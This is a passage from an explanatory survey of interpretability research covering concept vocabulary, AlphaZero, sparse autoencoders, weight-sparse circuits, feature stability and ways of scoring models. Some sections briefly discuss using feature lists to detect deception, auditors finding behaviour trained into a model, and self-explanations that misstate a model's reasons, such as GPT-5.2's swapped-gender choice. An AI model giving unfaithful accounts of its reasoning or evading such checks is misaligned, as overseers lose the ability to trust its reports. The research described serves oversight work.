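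### Do people need new words?

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, dispute the assumption behind concept bottlenecks that a field already has the right concepts. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently, so existing words rarely fit what a network has learned. They propose inventing words for the machine's concepts and for human concepts that people want to teach it. A useful new word is general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative.

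Hewitt and colleagues argue that a new word can be useful even if existing words could describe the same concept at length, which they grant may be possible. Without the word "house", for example, people would have to repeat a description every time and could not form words like "houseboat". They also expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as models improve, because machines that surpass people will use concepts that people lack, though others expect the gap to close.

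They tried the idea on Gemma, a language model, by adding a new word to its vocabulary and training only the numbers that represent that word. To capture Gemma's own idea of a good answer, they trained the word on answers that Gemma had scored high or low. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma scored its own answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good answers. They could then see that the "extremely" good answers tended to be effusive and that refusals often scored lowest. The new word helped them produce revealing examples, but they described their findings in ordinary English.

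Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, had already taught people machine concepts without naming them. They studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. Its network turns each position into a long list of numbers, and they searched for directions in those numbers that accounted for its plans. Among the directions that met their conditions, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest sum of absolute values, the quantity the lasso penalises.

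They then removed concepts that they could not teach to another program or that were not new. To judge novelty, they tried to rebuild each direction from patterns typical of human games and from patterns typical of AlphaZero's games. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match.

Four of the world's top grandmasters first solved puzzles based on three or four of these concepts, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

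| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each player attempted only 12 to 16 puzzles per round. Together, the players answered 13 of 52 correctly before seeing AlphaZero's solutions and 24 of 52 afterwards. The later puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group practised without seeing the solutions. The study is encouraging evidence that experts can learn from such a program, but it cannot show how much of the gain came from the concepts.

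It also only partly supports the case for new words. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where a pawn can chase it away, because the pawn's advance weakens the opponent's position. The grandmaster had missed this, but on seeing it called it clever and explained why in ordinary chess terms. Schut and colleagues note that provoking a weakness this way is an old idea. A queen sacrifice that it makes possible several moves later may be new. They found that many of AlphaZero's concepts combine known ideas in ways that break the usual principles, and a longer description can often convey such a combination.

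New words can also slow readers down, as unfamiliar terms did in the experiment with imaginary aliens. Chess players who study AlphaZero every day might soon make up the lost time, but a nurse who sees a term once a week probably would not.

### When a familiar name hides something new

Wetzel and colleagues observe that it is usually easy to check whether a network has learned a concept researchers already have in mind, but very difficult to find one that nobody expected. Using familiar vocabulary therefore favours the discoveries people were already prepared to make. For example, a bottleneck with ten named signs of arthritis cannot represent an eleventh separately. If the network has found an eleventh sign and the bottleneck leaks, that sign may affect the prediction through the value labelled "bone spurs".

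A rough match can also hide a difference. Researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activity tracked the sentiment of a text, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would give it a new name, to remind people that it probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in ways nobody has studied. This is sensible early in an investigation, when the ordinary name might discourage people from looking for the differences.

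People may also reject a real discovery because it does not fit what they know. Gambhir and colleagues imagine a physicist before 1920 whose program finds Newton's formula for gravity in the data, plus a small extra term. The physicist could blame the program's settings, distrust the model, or conclude that Newton's theory is incomplete. The asthma rule also conflicted with existing knowledge, but in that case the doctors were right that asthma is dangerous. When a pattern conflicts with what a field knows, there is reason to find out how it arose, because the conflict alone does not show whether the model or the field is wrong.

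How much a hospital should worry that a familiar name hides something new depends on the task. Radiologists who want to correct a prediction need concepts they can recognise at once, and a well-tested approximation may serve them better than an exact concept they have never heard of. Researchers looking for new signs of disease should test whether the familiar name fits before they trust it. They could collect X-rays in which the network's score for fluid is high but radiologists see none, and check what else those images share.

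## The five properties applied to large language models

A large language model is a neural network, often with billions of weights, trained to predict the next piece of a text. Nobody can read one the way a nurse reads a tree with two splits. Researchers can describe only parts of it, so they usually assess a description rather than the model itself. The tree was its own description, so one count of splits covered both. A description of a language model can be short even though the model is huge, it can change while the model stays the same, and it can be false, as a surrogate for a black box can.

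### Features, circuits and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it turns every token into a list of numbers, called the token's activity. Pythia-70m, a small model that researchers often study, uses 512 numbers per token. A feature is a direction in this activity, meaning a fixed pattern across the numbers that can be strong, weak or absent. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something recognisable, such as a quotation mark or a city. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that people also use "feature" for the thing in the text, and recommend distinguishing the internal pattern from what it represents.

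A single number in the list rarely has one clear meaning, probably because the network stores more features than it has numbers by letting the patterns overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. From the activity h it computes

z = σ(Wh + b), ĥ = Vz + c

Here z has many more entries than h, but the function σ sets most of them to zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, the matching column of V is that feature's direction, and ĥ is an attempt to rebuild h. Training minimises

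‖h − ĥ‖² + α × penalty(z)

where the penalty can be the sum of the entries' absolute values, as in the lasso. A common alternative, TopK, has no such penalty and keeps only the k largest entries. With 8,192 features and k = 64, it describes each token by 64 features. The method has a built-in limit. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, if two features always occur together in the data, rebuilding the activity gives no reliable way to tell them apart.

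A circuit is a set of connected parts that together perform one task, such as closing a quotation. The parts can be neurons, features from an autoencoder or larger units.

### Smaller circuits at a high price

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked how many individual weights in a language model have a short, true description. They compared ordinary models with weight-sparse ones, in which nearly all the weights are zero. They set sampled non-zero weights to zero, one at a time, and recorded where in a text the predictions changed. Another language model then proposed short rules to describe those places, such as "the token is *import* or *from*".

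Each rule was tested by restoring a removed weight only where the rule applied. Suppose removing the weight raises the model's loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the rule applies leaves the loss only 0.0002 above its original value, the rule accounts for 80 per cent of the effect. Restoring the weight only where the rule does not apply should then lower the loss very little. A rule passed if it accounted for at least 75 per cent of the effect, restoring the weight everywhere else accounted for at most 25 per cent, and the rule applied to no more than half the text. It also had to work on text that had not been used to write it.

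| Model | Share of weights at zero | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of Python code | about 99% | 15% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | about 98% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model of simple stories | no constraint | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | no constraint | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest to compare because they share a design and a body of text. Even in the sparse model, more than 90 per cent of the non-zero weights had no reliable rule.

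The sparse code model comes from Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero, until about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. They wrote 20 small tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways of continuing a program. An algorithm then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. At equal task performance, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text about equally well.

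The circuit for closing a quotation has 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it, which determines the closing mark the model writes. This is about as easy to follow as a small decision tree. But the circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the diagram shows only the nine that matter for this task.

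Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability. Sparse models, which have smaller circuits, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. At a fixed model size, removing more weights made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Larger models improved on both, but the researchers have not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable models.

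The count also depends on the units, as it did for trees with and without BMI as an input. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders partly because they expected descriptions in terms of neurons to need too many parts. But Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in one type of layer give descriptions as sparse as those from autoencoders. Anyone reporting a circuit's size therefore has to say what its parts are.

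### Predicting what the model will do

For language models, tests of simulatability measure whether an explanation helps someone predict the output. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for surprising behaviour, mostly in real conversations. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B was explaining a program with a function called randomNum(max, min). Its explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the correct range is 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, and in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs a and b.

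A second language model, the predictor, then read each conversation and estimated whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. In some conditions it could also use a tool that reads Gemma's activity. One tool was a sparse autoencoder with a written label for each feature, and two others were networks that describe activity in words. None of the tools improved the predictor's estimates compared with reading the conversation alone. The result was the same for a second target model and for predictors from three companies. The result does not cover methods that change a network's activity, because the predictor could only read that activity.

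Explanations that models write about themselves have done better. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease. Five other models predicted the answers for similar patients, with and without the first model's explanation. The researchers measured

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

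If the predictors improve from 70 to 79 per cent, they gain 9 of the 30 points available, which counts as a gain of 30 per cent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanation also helped the predictors more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger.

However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation was that it avoided taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

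A model's explanations may help people predict its behaviour less than they help other models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Explanations raised their accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, about 5 per cent of the possible gain, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. A language model doing the same task agreed with the people's predictions only about 60 per cent of the time. The study is small and its questions differ from those of Mayne and colleagues, but it is a good reason not to treat a model's success at prediction as evidence about human understanding.

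A circuit can also support predictions, at least on a narrow task. Gao and colleagues studied how a sparse model decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. They found that it averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average. As predicted, the complete sparse model failed on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. People want to be able to make such predictions when they understand a mechanism, but each circuit took a researcher roughly a day and covered one choice between two symbols.

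### Testing a claimed circuit

A circuit can be small and easy to read but still describe the model inaccurately. Gao and colleagues tested theirs with two interventions. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activity, and the model could still do the task. Then they removed only the circuit, and performance fell sharply. These tests show that the circuit is sufficient for the task and that the model needs its parts. The tests do not show whether the parts do the same job in the complete model as they do alone.

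Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found cases where a circuit that is easy to interpret may not reflect how the model works. One task used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the model should continue with "him". The search for circuits used only sentences that paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second.

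Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs produced a circuit that met the target. The complete model was right about 81 per cent of the time when both names had the same gender, so it could not have been relying on the opposite of the second name's gender. Many of the circuits were almost always wrong on those sentences. Like the rule that the hospital's network flags patients on oxygen, these circuits matched the model on the original cases but were false explanations of its behaviour.

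In another test, Drori searched for a circuit that would predict "is" after a sentence had named a man and "when" after it had named a woman, at the point where the sentence needed "he" or "she". A circuit of about 30 parts did this with more than 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about ten parts for the real task. Since the model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, the search had probably assembled the circuit from parts that normally do other things. Some parts of the circuits for real tasks also behaved differently in isolation. One responded to women's names in the isolated circuit but to men's names in the complete model.

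As Drori says, these results are stronger evidence against the search method than against sparse models. They may also overstate the problem in OpenAI's circuits. Drori set the unused parts to zero because this gave smaller circuits than fixing them at their average values, but later suspected that using the averages would have given more faithful circuits. With averages, the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name would have needed about 100 parts. A reply to the post recommends removing random or deliberately awkward combinations of the unused parts, because a search that removes them all at once can choose parts whose effects happen to cancel out.

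The same problem can arise when researchers trace circuits with cross-layer transcoders, which replace part of a network's computation with sparse features. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on an artificial network whose workings are known. The transcoders could turn a calculation with several successive steps into a sum of one-step calculations. The outputs matched, but the description omitted the intermediate steps.

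### Different features from the same model

Two people who train a sparse autoencoder on the same model can end up with different lists of features, simply because training starts from random numbers. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three autoencoders on Pythia-70m with the same text in the same order. They counted a feature as stable if both other autoencoders had one pointing in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.)

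With 64 features active at a time, 64 per cent of the features were stable. With 128 it was 56 per cent, and with 256 only 3.4 per cent. Most features in the last group were rarely active, but even among the rest only about 16 per cent were stable. Lim and colleagues could predict fairly well from a single run which features would recur. Given one stable and one unstable feature, they could tell which was which 87 per cent of the time using six simple statistics. The best single predictor was how close a feature lay to its neighbours. Crowded features were more stable than isolated ones, contrary to what the researchers expected.

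Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, had shown that larger autoencoders can learn different features from one training run to the next. They paired each feature in one run with a single feature in another, and counted the two as shared only if they matched closely in both the encoder and the decoder. In Llama 3 8B, two runs with 131,000 features each shared only 30 per cent of them. In the smaller Pythia 160M, two runs shared 42 per cent, and across nine runs, an average of about 35 per cent of each run's features appeared in no other run.

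"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" concludes that the list of features a sparse autoencoder finds is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete inventory of what the model uses. This matters for safety checks because some researchers hoped to list all of a model's features and use the list to establish, for example, that the model will never lie. If one autoencoder finds no feature for deception, another trained on the same data might still find one.

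In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2. About 52 per cent of features recurred in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent recurred in at most 5 per cent. Removing stable features damaged the rebuilt activity far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. As a group, though, the unstable features covered nearly the same region of activity in every run, so they are not simply noise.

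To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the autoencoders found them almost every time. The other 20 all lay in one plane, and features in that plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. The data determined the plane but not how to divide it into features, just as the hospital's records determined the combined weight of two breathing counts but not the weight of each.

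Greater stability can also reduce accuracy. An autoencoder with the lasso penalty had almost no unstable features but captured 83 per cent of the variation in GPT-2's activity, compared with 89 per cent for a TopK autoencoder with a similar number of active features.

The language model is the same in every run and only its description changes, just as LIME gives varying explanations of a fixed network. People who want to understand the model therefore have to decide which differences between the lists matter.

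### What a label covers

A feature starts as an unlabeled list of numbers, and researchers now usually use another language model to label it. This model reads passages in which the feature is active and writes a phrase such as "adverbs that express frequency". A common check, the detection score, measures how well a model can use the phrase to pick out other passages that activate the feature.

A high score for a feature's label does not show that the feature reflects anything the model has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, and some features still received high-scoring labels. Few of those features recurred in other runs. Paulo and Belrose found a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its label scored 0.865, but the closest feature in the second run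 had a quite different label.

Labels contain some information about stability. In Gerasimov and colleagues' trained model, the word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the labels for unstable features and 11 per cent of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4 per cent of the labels for unstable features and 32 per cent of those for stable ones. Given only the label, another language model could identify whether a feature was stable or unstable with 88 per cent accuracy.

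Even a correct label can be too coarse. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a neuron in OpenAI's sparse code model that responds mainly to numbers. The label "detects digits" describes it well, but the rules for its nine incoming weights separate numbers with one, two and three digits, among other cases. A programmer who wants to know why the model handles 99 and 100 differently would need the finer description.

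The language of the labels also limits what researchers can find. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's rules could refer to nearby tokens but not to meanings, such as whether a phrase refers to a person. A weight that responds to people would count as uninterpretable in their test, so their percentages are a lower bound for what a richer language could describe. A weight that the rules can't describe is therefore not evidence that people lack the words for it, which is the issue in the dispute over new vocabulary. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does.

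Labels are easier to check when the right answer is known. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 84 circuits in partly artificial models, in which an AI agent has to name the role of each component and the task of the whole circuit. Neither success on this benchmark nor detection scores would show that a label suits its reader.

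### Explanatory virtues

Researchers sometimes have to choose between explanations that both look convincing. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) mentions two incompatible published accounts of how the same network solves the same task. It proposes choosing between explanations by their explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. It draws these virtues from several traditions in the philosophy of science.

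Besides being causal and falsifiable, an explanation of a network's mechanism must concern the network itself and refer to things that really exist inside it. Among explanations that qualify, they give most importance to three virtues:

- Simplicity, which they measure by the number of things an explanation assumes, by its length in bits, or by the shortest program that could produce it.
- Fruitfulness, or how well the explanation predicts data that nobody had when they devised it.
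- Being hard to vary, which means that no small change improves the balance between fit and complexity, log P(data | explanation) − complexity(explanation).

Many of Drori's circuits were simple but failed on new kinds of sentence, which shows why fruitfulness belongs on the list. Sparse autoencoders can do badly on the last virtue, because a researcher can freely add or drop some features that hardly affect what the language model does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also find that choosing autoencoders by description length, instead of by the number of active features, gives a principled way to decide how many features an autoencoder should have.

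They judge that researchers studying circuits take accuracy seriously but do little to connect one circuit with another or to find general laws. They are most hopeful about compact proofs, which turn an explanation into a mathematical guarantee of how well the network performs. A better explanation gives a shorter proof or a tighter guarantee. Nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

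Their virtues overlap with the five properties but are meant for judging whether an explanation is likely to be true. Simplicity resembles parsimony, and fruitfulness is close to what simulation tests measure. Their main list reasonably omits suitability for an audience, because an explanation is no more likely to be true if a nurse can read it, although it may still be the one the nurse needs.

### Is usefulness enough?

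Someone could object that these standards are irrelevant. If no one can follow the whole model, a description of it is a tool, and people should judge it only by whether it helps them do something, such as find a hidden fault or predict a failure. Krishnan's argument about interpretability in general supports a similar conclusion. The instability of features also seems to support the objection, because there may be no single correct list of features for a description to match.

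Williams and colleagues accept part of this. They see no reason to expect a single true way to divide up a network, just as biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells without asking which level is the true one. They would judge each division by how well it supports prediction, intervention and an understanding of causes. This standard is broader than success at one task, but it still rules out a circuit that misrepresents the causes.

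Tests of usefulness can, as the objection holds, reveal weaknesses in tools that look good by other standards. Sparse autoencoders produce plausible labels, and only a practical test showed that they did not help Karvonen and colleagues' predictor. But the same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, in which auditors looked for odd behaviour that researchers had trained into a model. Unless people know why a tool worked, its score on one task is weak evidence of how well it will do on the next.

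A score of zero could mean that the labels were wrong, that the features were missing, or that the predictor ignored them. Karvonen and colleagues had to read the tools' outputs to find out which. The outputs nearly always mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever connected the two. One tool's outputs stated the causal link in only 0.6 per cent of the cases where it existed. Better names for features would probably not have solved that problem.

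Testing usefulness on more tasks would have caught Drori's faulty circuits, but only if someone had thought to include sentences with two men or two women. Drori thought of these sentences by asking which other rule could produce the same answers, which is a question about descriptive accuracy.

Knowing which property an explanation lacks also helps researchers choose a remedy. When features are unstable, researchers can pool several runs and keep the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues did this and, after brief retraining, obtained more stable autoencoders that reconstructed GPT-2's activity nearly as well as ordinary ones. Pooling would not fix a circuit that describes the wrong rule, which needs a harder test, or a correct label that its reader cannot understand, which needs rewording.

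## Comparing whole models and the search for a single measure

People who choose a model have to accept its weak properties along with its strong ones. Sankaran compared six models on one artificial dataset to show how they behave on the same task. When he discusses this comparison, he names all five properties, from parsimony to contextual relevance, although his table of principles has a different list. He calls interpretability a "constellation" of these properties and finds these terms more useful than "interpretable" and "black box".

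### A simulated study of microbes

The imaginary study measures the levels of 144 microbe species in 500 people at 50 different times, or 7,200 measurements per person. Some of the people have a disease, and the models have to predict which ones.

Sankaran built the data from 25 artificial communities of microbes. Within a community, each species has a 70 per cent chance of staying rare, and a 10 per cent chance each of increasing, decreasing or blooming for a while. Each person's microbes are a random mixture of the 25 communities. He sorted the people into 24 groups with similar mixtures, then chose 12 groups at random and gave everyone in them the disease. People with similar mixtures therefore tend to have the same disease status, but the link between microbes and disease is highly nonlinear.

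He trained a logistic regression and a decision tree on the raw measurements. The regression used the lasso penalty, which set most of its weights to zero. He then retrained both on two summaries of each species, its trend over time and its curvature, which left 288 inputs. The other two models were neural networks that used the raw data. One was a transformer, the type of network used in large language models. The other was a concept bottleneck model, which estimated which of the 25 communities were prominent in a person before predicting the disease.

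### Six profiles

The table gives a profile of each model. Sankaran measured the entries in plain type. Those in italics are judgements or estimates based on the form of the model.

| Model | Parsimony | Simulatability | Accuracy on held-out data | Stability: features shared by two separate fits | Contextual relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, raw data | 37 weights | *Slow* | 78.0% | 2 | *Weak: single species at single times* |
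| Tree, raw data | 13 splits | *Easy* | 70.2% | Not measured | *Weak: single species at single times* |
| Regression, summaries | 50 weights | *Slow, and needs the summaries first* | 87.8% | 18 | *Good: trends and curvature* |
| Tree, summaries | 2 splits | *Very easy, given the summaries* | 69.6% | Not measured | *Good: trends and curvature* |
| Transformer | *About 1.5 million weights* | *Impossible by hand* | 83.2% | Not measured | *Poor without further analysis* |
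| Concept bottleneck | *25 concepts, but about 1.7 million weights* | *Impossible by hand* | 84.0% | Not measured | *Good if biologists recognise the communities* |

No biologist tested any of the models. Sankaran relied on his own judgement in saying that the transformer's internal numbers are neither parsimonious nor simulatable, and that trends and curvature match the vocabulary of experts.

Sankaran prefers the regression on summaries. It has more weights than the regression on raw data, but it is more accurate and more stable, and its inputs are more familiar. This illustrates why counting parts is not enough to decide which model is more interpretable. The comparison favours the summaries, though, because Sankaran chose them knowing how he had generated the data. He suspects that even the best possible model would be wrong about 13 per cent of the time, so the regression on summaries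 has almost no room to improve. Researchers with real patients would not know in advance that trends and curvature were the right things to calculate.

The accuracy figures for the networks are less certain than they look. Sankaran tested the transformer on 125 people, so 83.2 per cent means it was right about 104 of them. If he tested the concept bottleneck on the same number, it was right about 105, and a difference of one person is too small to show that either network is better.

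The stability figures also need care, because the features in the two regressions were selected from lists of very different lengths. Two random selections of 37 from the 7,200 raw measurements would share 0.2 on average, while two random selections of 50 from the 288 summaries would share about nine. The overlap of two for the raw data is therefore about ten times what chance would produce, and the overlap of 18 for the summaries is only about twice. But someone who has learned one list of features cares how much of it will reappear in another fit, which is roughly a twentieth for the raw data and a third for the summaries.

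The accuracy column covers only predictions, so understanding the transformer requires a separate explanation. Sankaran used integrated gradients, a method that moves step by step from a blank reference to a person's actual data and adds up how strongly each measurement affects the prediction along the way. The results for two people suggested that a dip in one species around the twentieth time point was a sign of health, though he warns that this may not hold for others. He also describes a way to test such explanations, in which researchers hide the supposedly important measurements, retrain the model and see whether it performs worse. Without such a test, the descriptive accuracy of the transformer's explanation is unknown.

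### How the properties affect each other

Parsimony and stability conflict in the regression on raw data because the lasso tends to keep only one of two similar inputs, and a species usually has nearly the same level at consecutive time points. One fit might keep the level at time 20 and another the level at time 21, so the two fits would share no feature even though both rely on the same species in the same period. The summaries largely avoid this problem because they combine all 50 measurements of a species.

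The summaries make the model harder to work out by hand. The regression on raw data needs only 37 measurements from each person. The regression on summaries needs 50 summaries, each calculated from 50 measurements, so someone starting from the raw data would need between 1,250 and 2,500 measurements. A biologist with software that calculates the summaries would hardly notice the difference.

The summaries raised the regression's accuracy by 9.8 percentage points but lowered the tree's by 0.6, which surprised Sankaran. A possible reason is that many species are each weakly predictive of the disease. The regression can combine 50 weak predictors in a weighted sum, while a tree with two splits can use only two.

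Requiring a network to use familiar concepts may reduce its accuracy, as it did in the models for birds, because the network can no longer use whatever patterns predict best. Sankaran's (2024) simulation is inconclusive on this point. He published it in May and added larger simulated studies when he revised it that August.

| People in the study | Regression on summaries | Transformer | Concept bottleneck |
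|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 87.8% | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| 1,000 | 85.4% | 76.0% | 73.2% |
| 5,000 | 85.3% | 86.4% | 88.2% |
| 10,000 | 85.5% | 87.7% | 89.0% |

The bottleneck did worse than the transformer in the two smaller studies and better in the two larger ones. But the transformer's result for 500 people rose from 83.2 to 86.4 per cent between the versions, a bigger change than any of the gaps between the two networks. The bottleneck's concepts were also the ingredients from which Sankaran had made the disease, so he could label all of them correctly without extra work, an advantage that real bottlenecks lack.

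Which model is most accurate also depends on the size of the study. The regression on summaries is the most accurate with 500 people, but both networks beat it with 10,000. A profile therefore describes a model trained on a certain amount of data, and a hospital with more records might reasonably choose a different model.

### Adding up the scores

One way to turn a profile into a single number is to score each property and add up the scores. Vincent Margot and George Luta do this for models made of trees or rules in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*. They use three scores, which normally lie between 0 and 1:

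predictivity = 1 − (error of the model / error of a baseline)

stability = 2 × (rules that two fits share) / (rules in the first fit + rules in the second)

simplicity = (conditions in the shortest model compared) / (conditions in this model)

The baseline always predicts the average or the most common class. If it is wrong about 20 per cent of patients and the model about 12 per cent, the model's predictivity is 0.4. If two fits have eight and twelve rules and share five, the stability is 0.5. Two samples would almost never produce exactly the same threshold, so Margot and Luta sort the thresholds into ranges before they compare the rules. The final score is

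α₁ × predictivity + α₂ × stability + α₃ × simplicity

where the weights α₁, α₂ and α₃ add up to 1. Whoever does the analysis chooses them.

The choice can decide the winner. Here are two invented models, with two sets of weights in the same order as the scores:

| Model | Predictivity | Stability | Simplicity | Total with weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | Total with weights 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
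| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Model A ranks higher whenever the weight on predictivity is more than four-thirds of the weight on simplicity. A hospital cannot tell from the two models whether it should value predictivity that much.

Changing the weights can also reverse the ranking of real scores. Margot and Luta compared five methods on six datasets with numerical outcomes, giving each property a weight of one third. On data about ozone levels, SIRUS, a method designed to produce stable rules, scored 0.63, and the Covering Algorithm, designed to produce very simple models, scored 0.59. With weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, SIRUS would score 0.52 and the Covering Algorithm 0.70. Margot and Luta also tried giving less weight to scores that varied more, and the results were very similar to those with equal weights. This suggests that the choice between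 those two weightings matters little, but it doesn't help someone who cares mainly about simplicity. Margot and Luta leave the best choice of weights to future work.

Adding an irrelevant model to the comparison can also change the ranking, because each model's simplicity is measured against the shortest one. Suppose the shortest model has 12 conditions, A has 30 and B has 15. The simplicity scores of A and B are then 0.4 and 0.8, as in the table. If a crude model with only four conditions is added, A's simplicity falls to 0.13 and B's to 0.27. With weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, A now scores 0.48 overall and B scores 0.45, although B was ahead before and neither model has changed. Margot and Luta acknowledge that a score makes sense only within the set of methods being compared.

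A model can have a high total score despite a serious weakness. A decision tree scored 0.71 on white wine quality data, the highest total of the three methods compared. It was perfectly stable and nearly the simplest, but it made only 13 per cent fewer errors than always guessing the most common grade. Margot and Luta remark that the other scores may not be worth looking at if a model isn't accurate enough.

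Their results do support treating the properties as separate. If the three scores measured one property, they should rise and fall together. Across the datasets with numerical outcomes, the correlation between predictivity and simplicity was −0.27, and the other two correlations were about −0.1. For datasets with classes, all three were close to zero. These figures come from a handful of methods, some of them designed to be strong on one property, so they are weak evidence about models in general.

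The formula also leaves out much of what people need from a model. It gives 100 rules with one condition each the same score as one rule with 100 conditions, which Margot and Luta admit is debatable, and it does not account for the vocabulary of the field. They suggest that a program could estimate relevance by measuring how closely a model's inputs and its outcome are related in a collection of texts. Such a program would probably connect asthma with pneumonia, but it would not show whether a nurse understood the rule about asthma.

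### Minimum standards and outright winners

Minimum standards prevent a model from making up for a serious weakness with strengths elsewhere. A minimum predictivity of 0.5 would have excluded the wine tree. But the result depends on which minimums are set. Requiring a predictivity of 0.7 leaves only model A, requiring a simplicity of 0.5 leaves only model B, and requiring both leaves neither. Minimum standards also do not measure how far a model exceeds them, so they cannot rank two models that pass.

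A more cautious rule is that one model beats another only if it is no worse on any property and better on at least one. Researchers call a model Pareto-optimal if no other model beats it in this way. The rule requires neither weights nor a common scale for the properties, which is consistent with Räz's doubts about a single degree of interpretability. Bertsimas and Digalakis applied it to accuracy and stability when they discarded decision trees that another tree matched or beat on both.

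Sometimes the choice of weights doesn't affect which method ranks first. On data about students' final grades, SIRUS had the highest predictivity and simplicity of the five methods and tied for the highest stability, so it would rank first with any set of positive weights.

On the ozone data, the rule eliminates none of the models. An ordinary regression tree scored 0.55 for predictivity and 0.12 for simplicity, both well below SIRUS's 0.60 and 0.29. The rule keeps the tree only because its stability was 1.00 and SIRUS's was 0.99. A sensible user would ignore such a small difference, but deciding which differences to ignore again requires judgement.

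The more properties a comparison includes, the less often one model beats another on all of them. If models' scores on different properties were unrelated and never tied, one of two randomly chosen models would beat the other on both of two properties half the time, but on all of five properties only one time in sixteen. A hospital could set minimum standards where a failure would be dangerous, discard any model that another clearly beats, and have the people responsible choose from the rest based on their scores on each property. They would still have to make trade-offs, but everyone could see which ones they had made.

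### One definition instead of several scores

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, take a different approach and propose a single definition. They imagine two routes from a case to an answer in the user's own terms. On one route, the computer runs the model and someone translates the output. On the other, someone translates the inputs and the user works out the answer. The model is interpretable to that user if both routes always end in the same place:

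translation(model(x)) = user(translation(x)), for every possible input x

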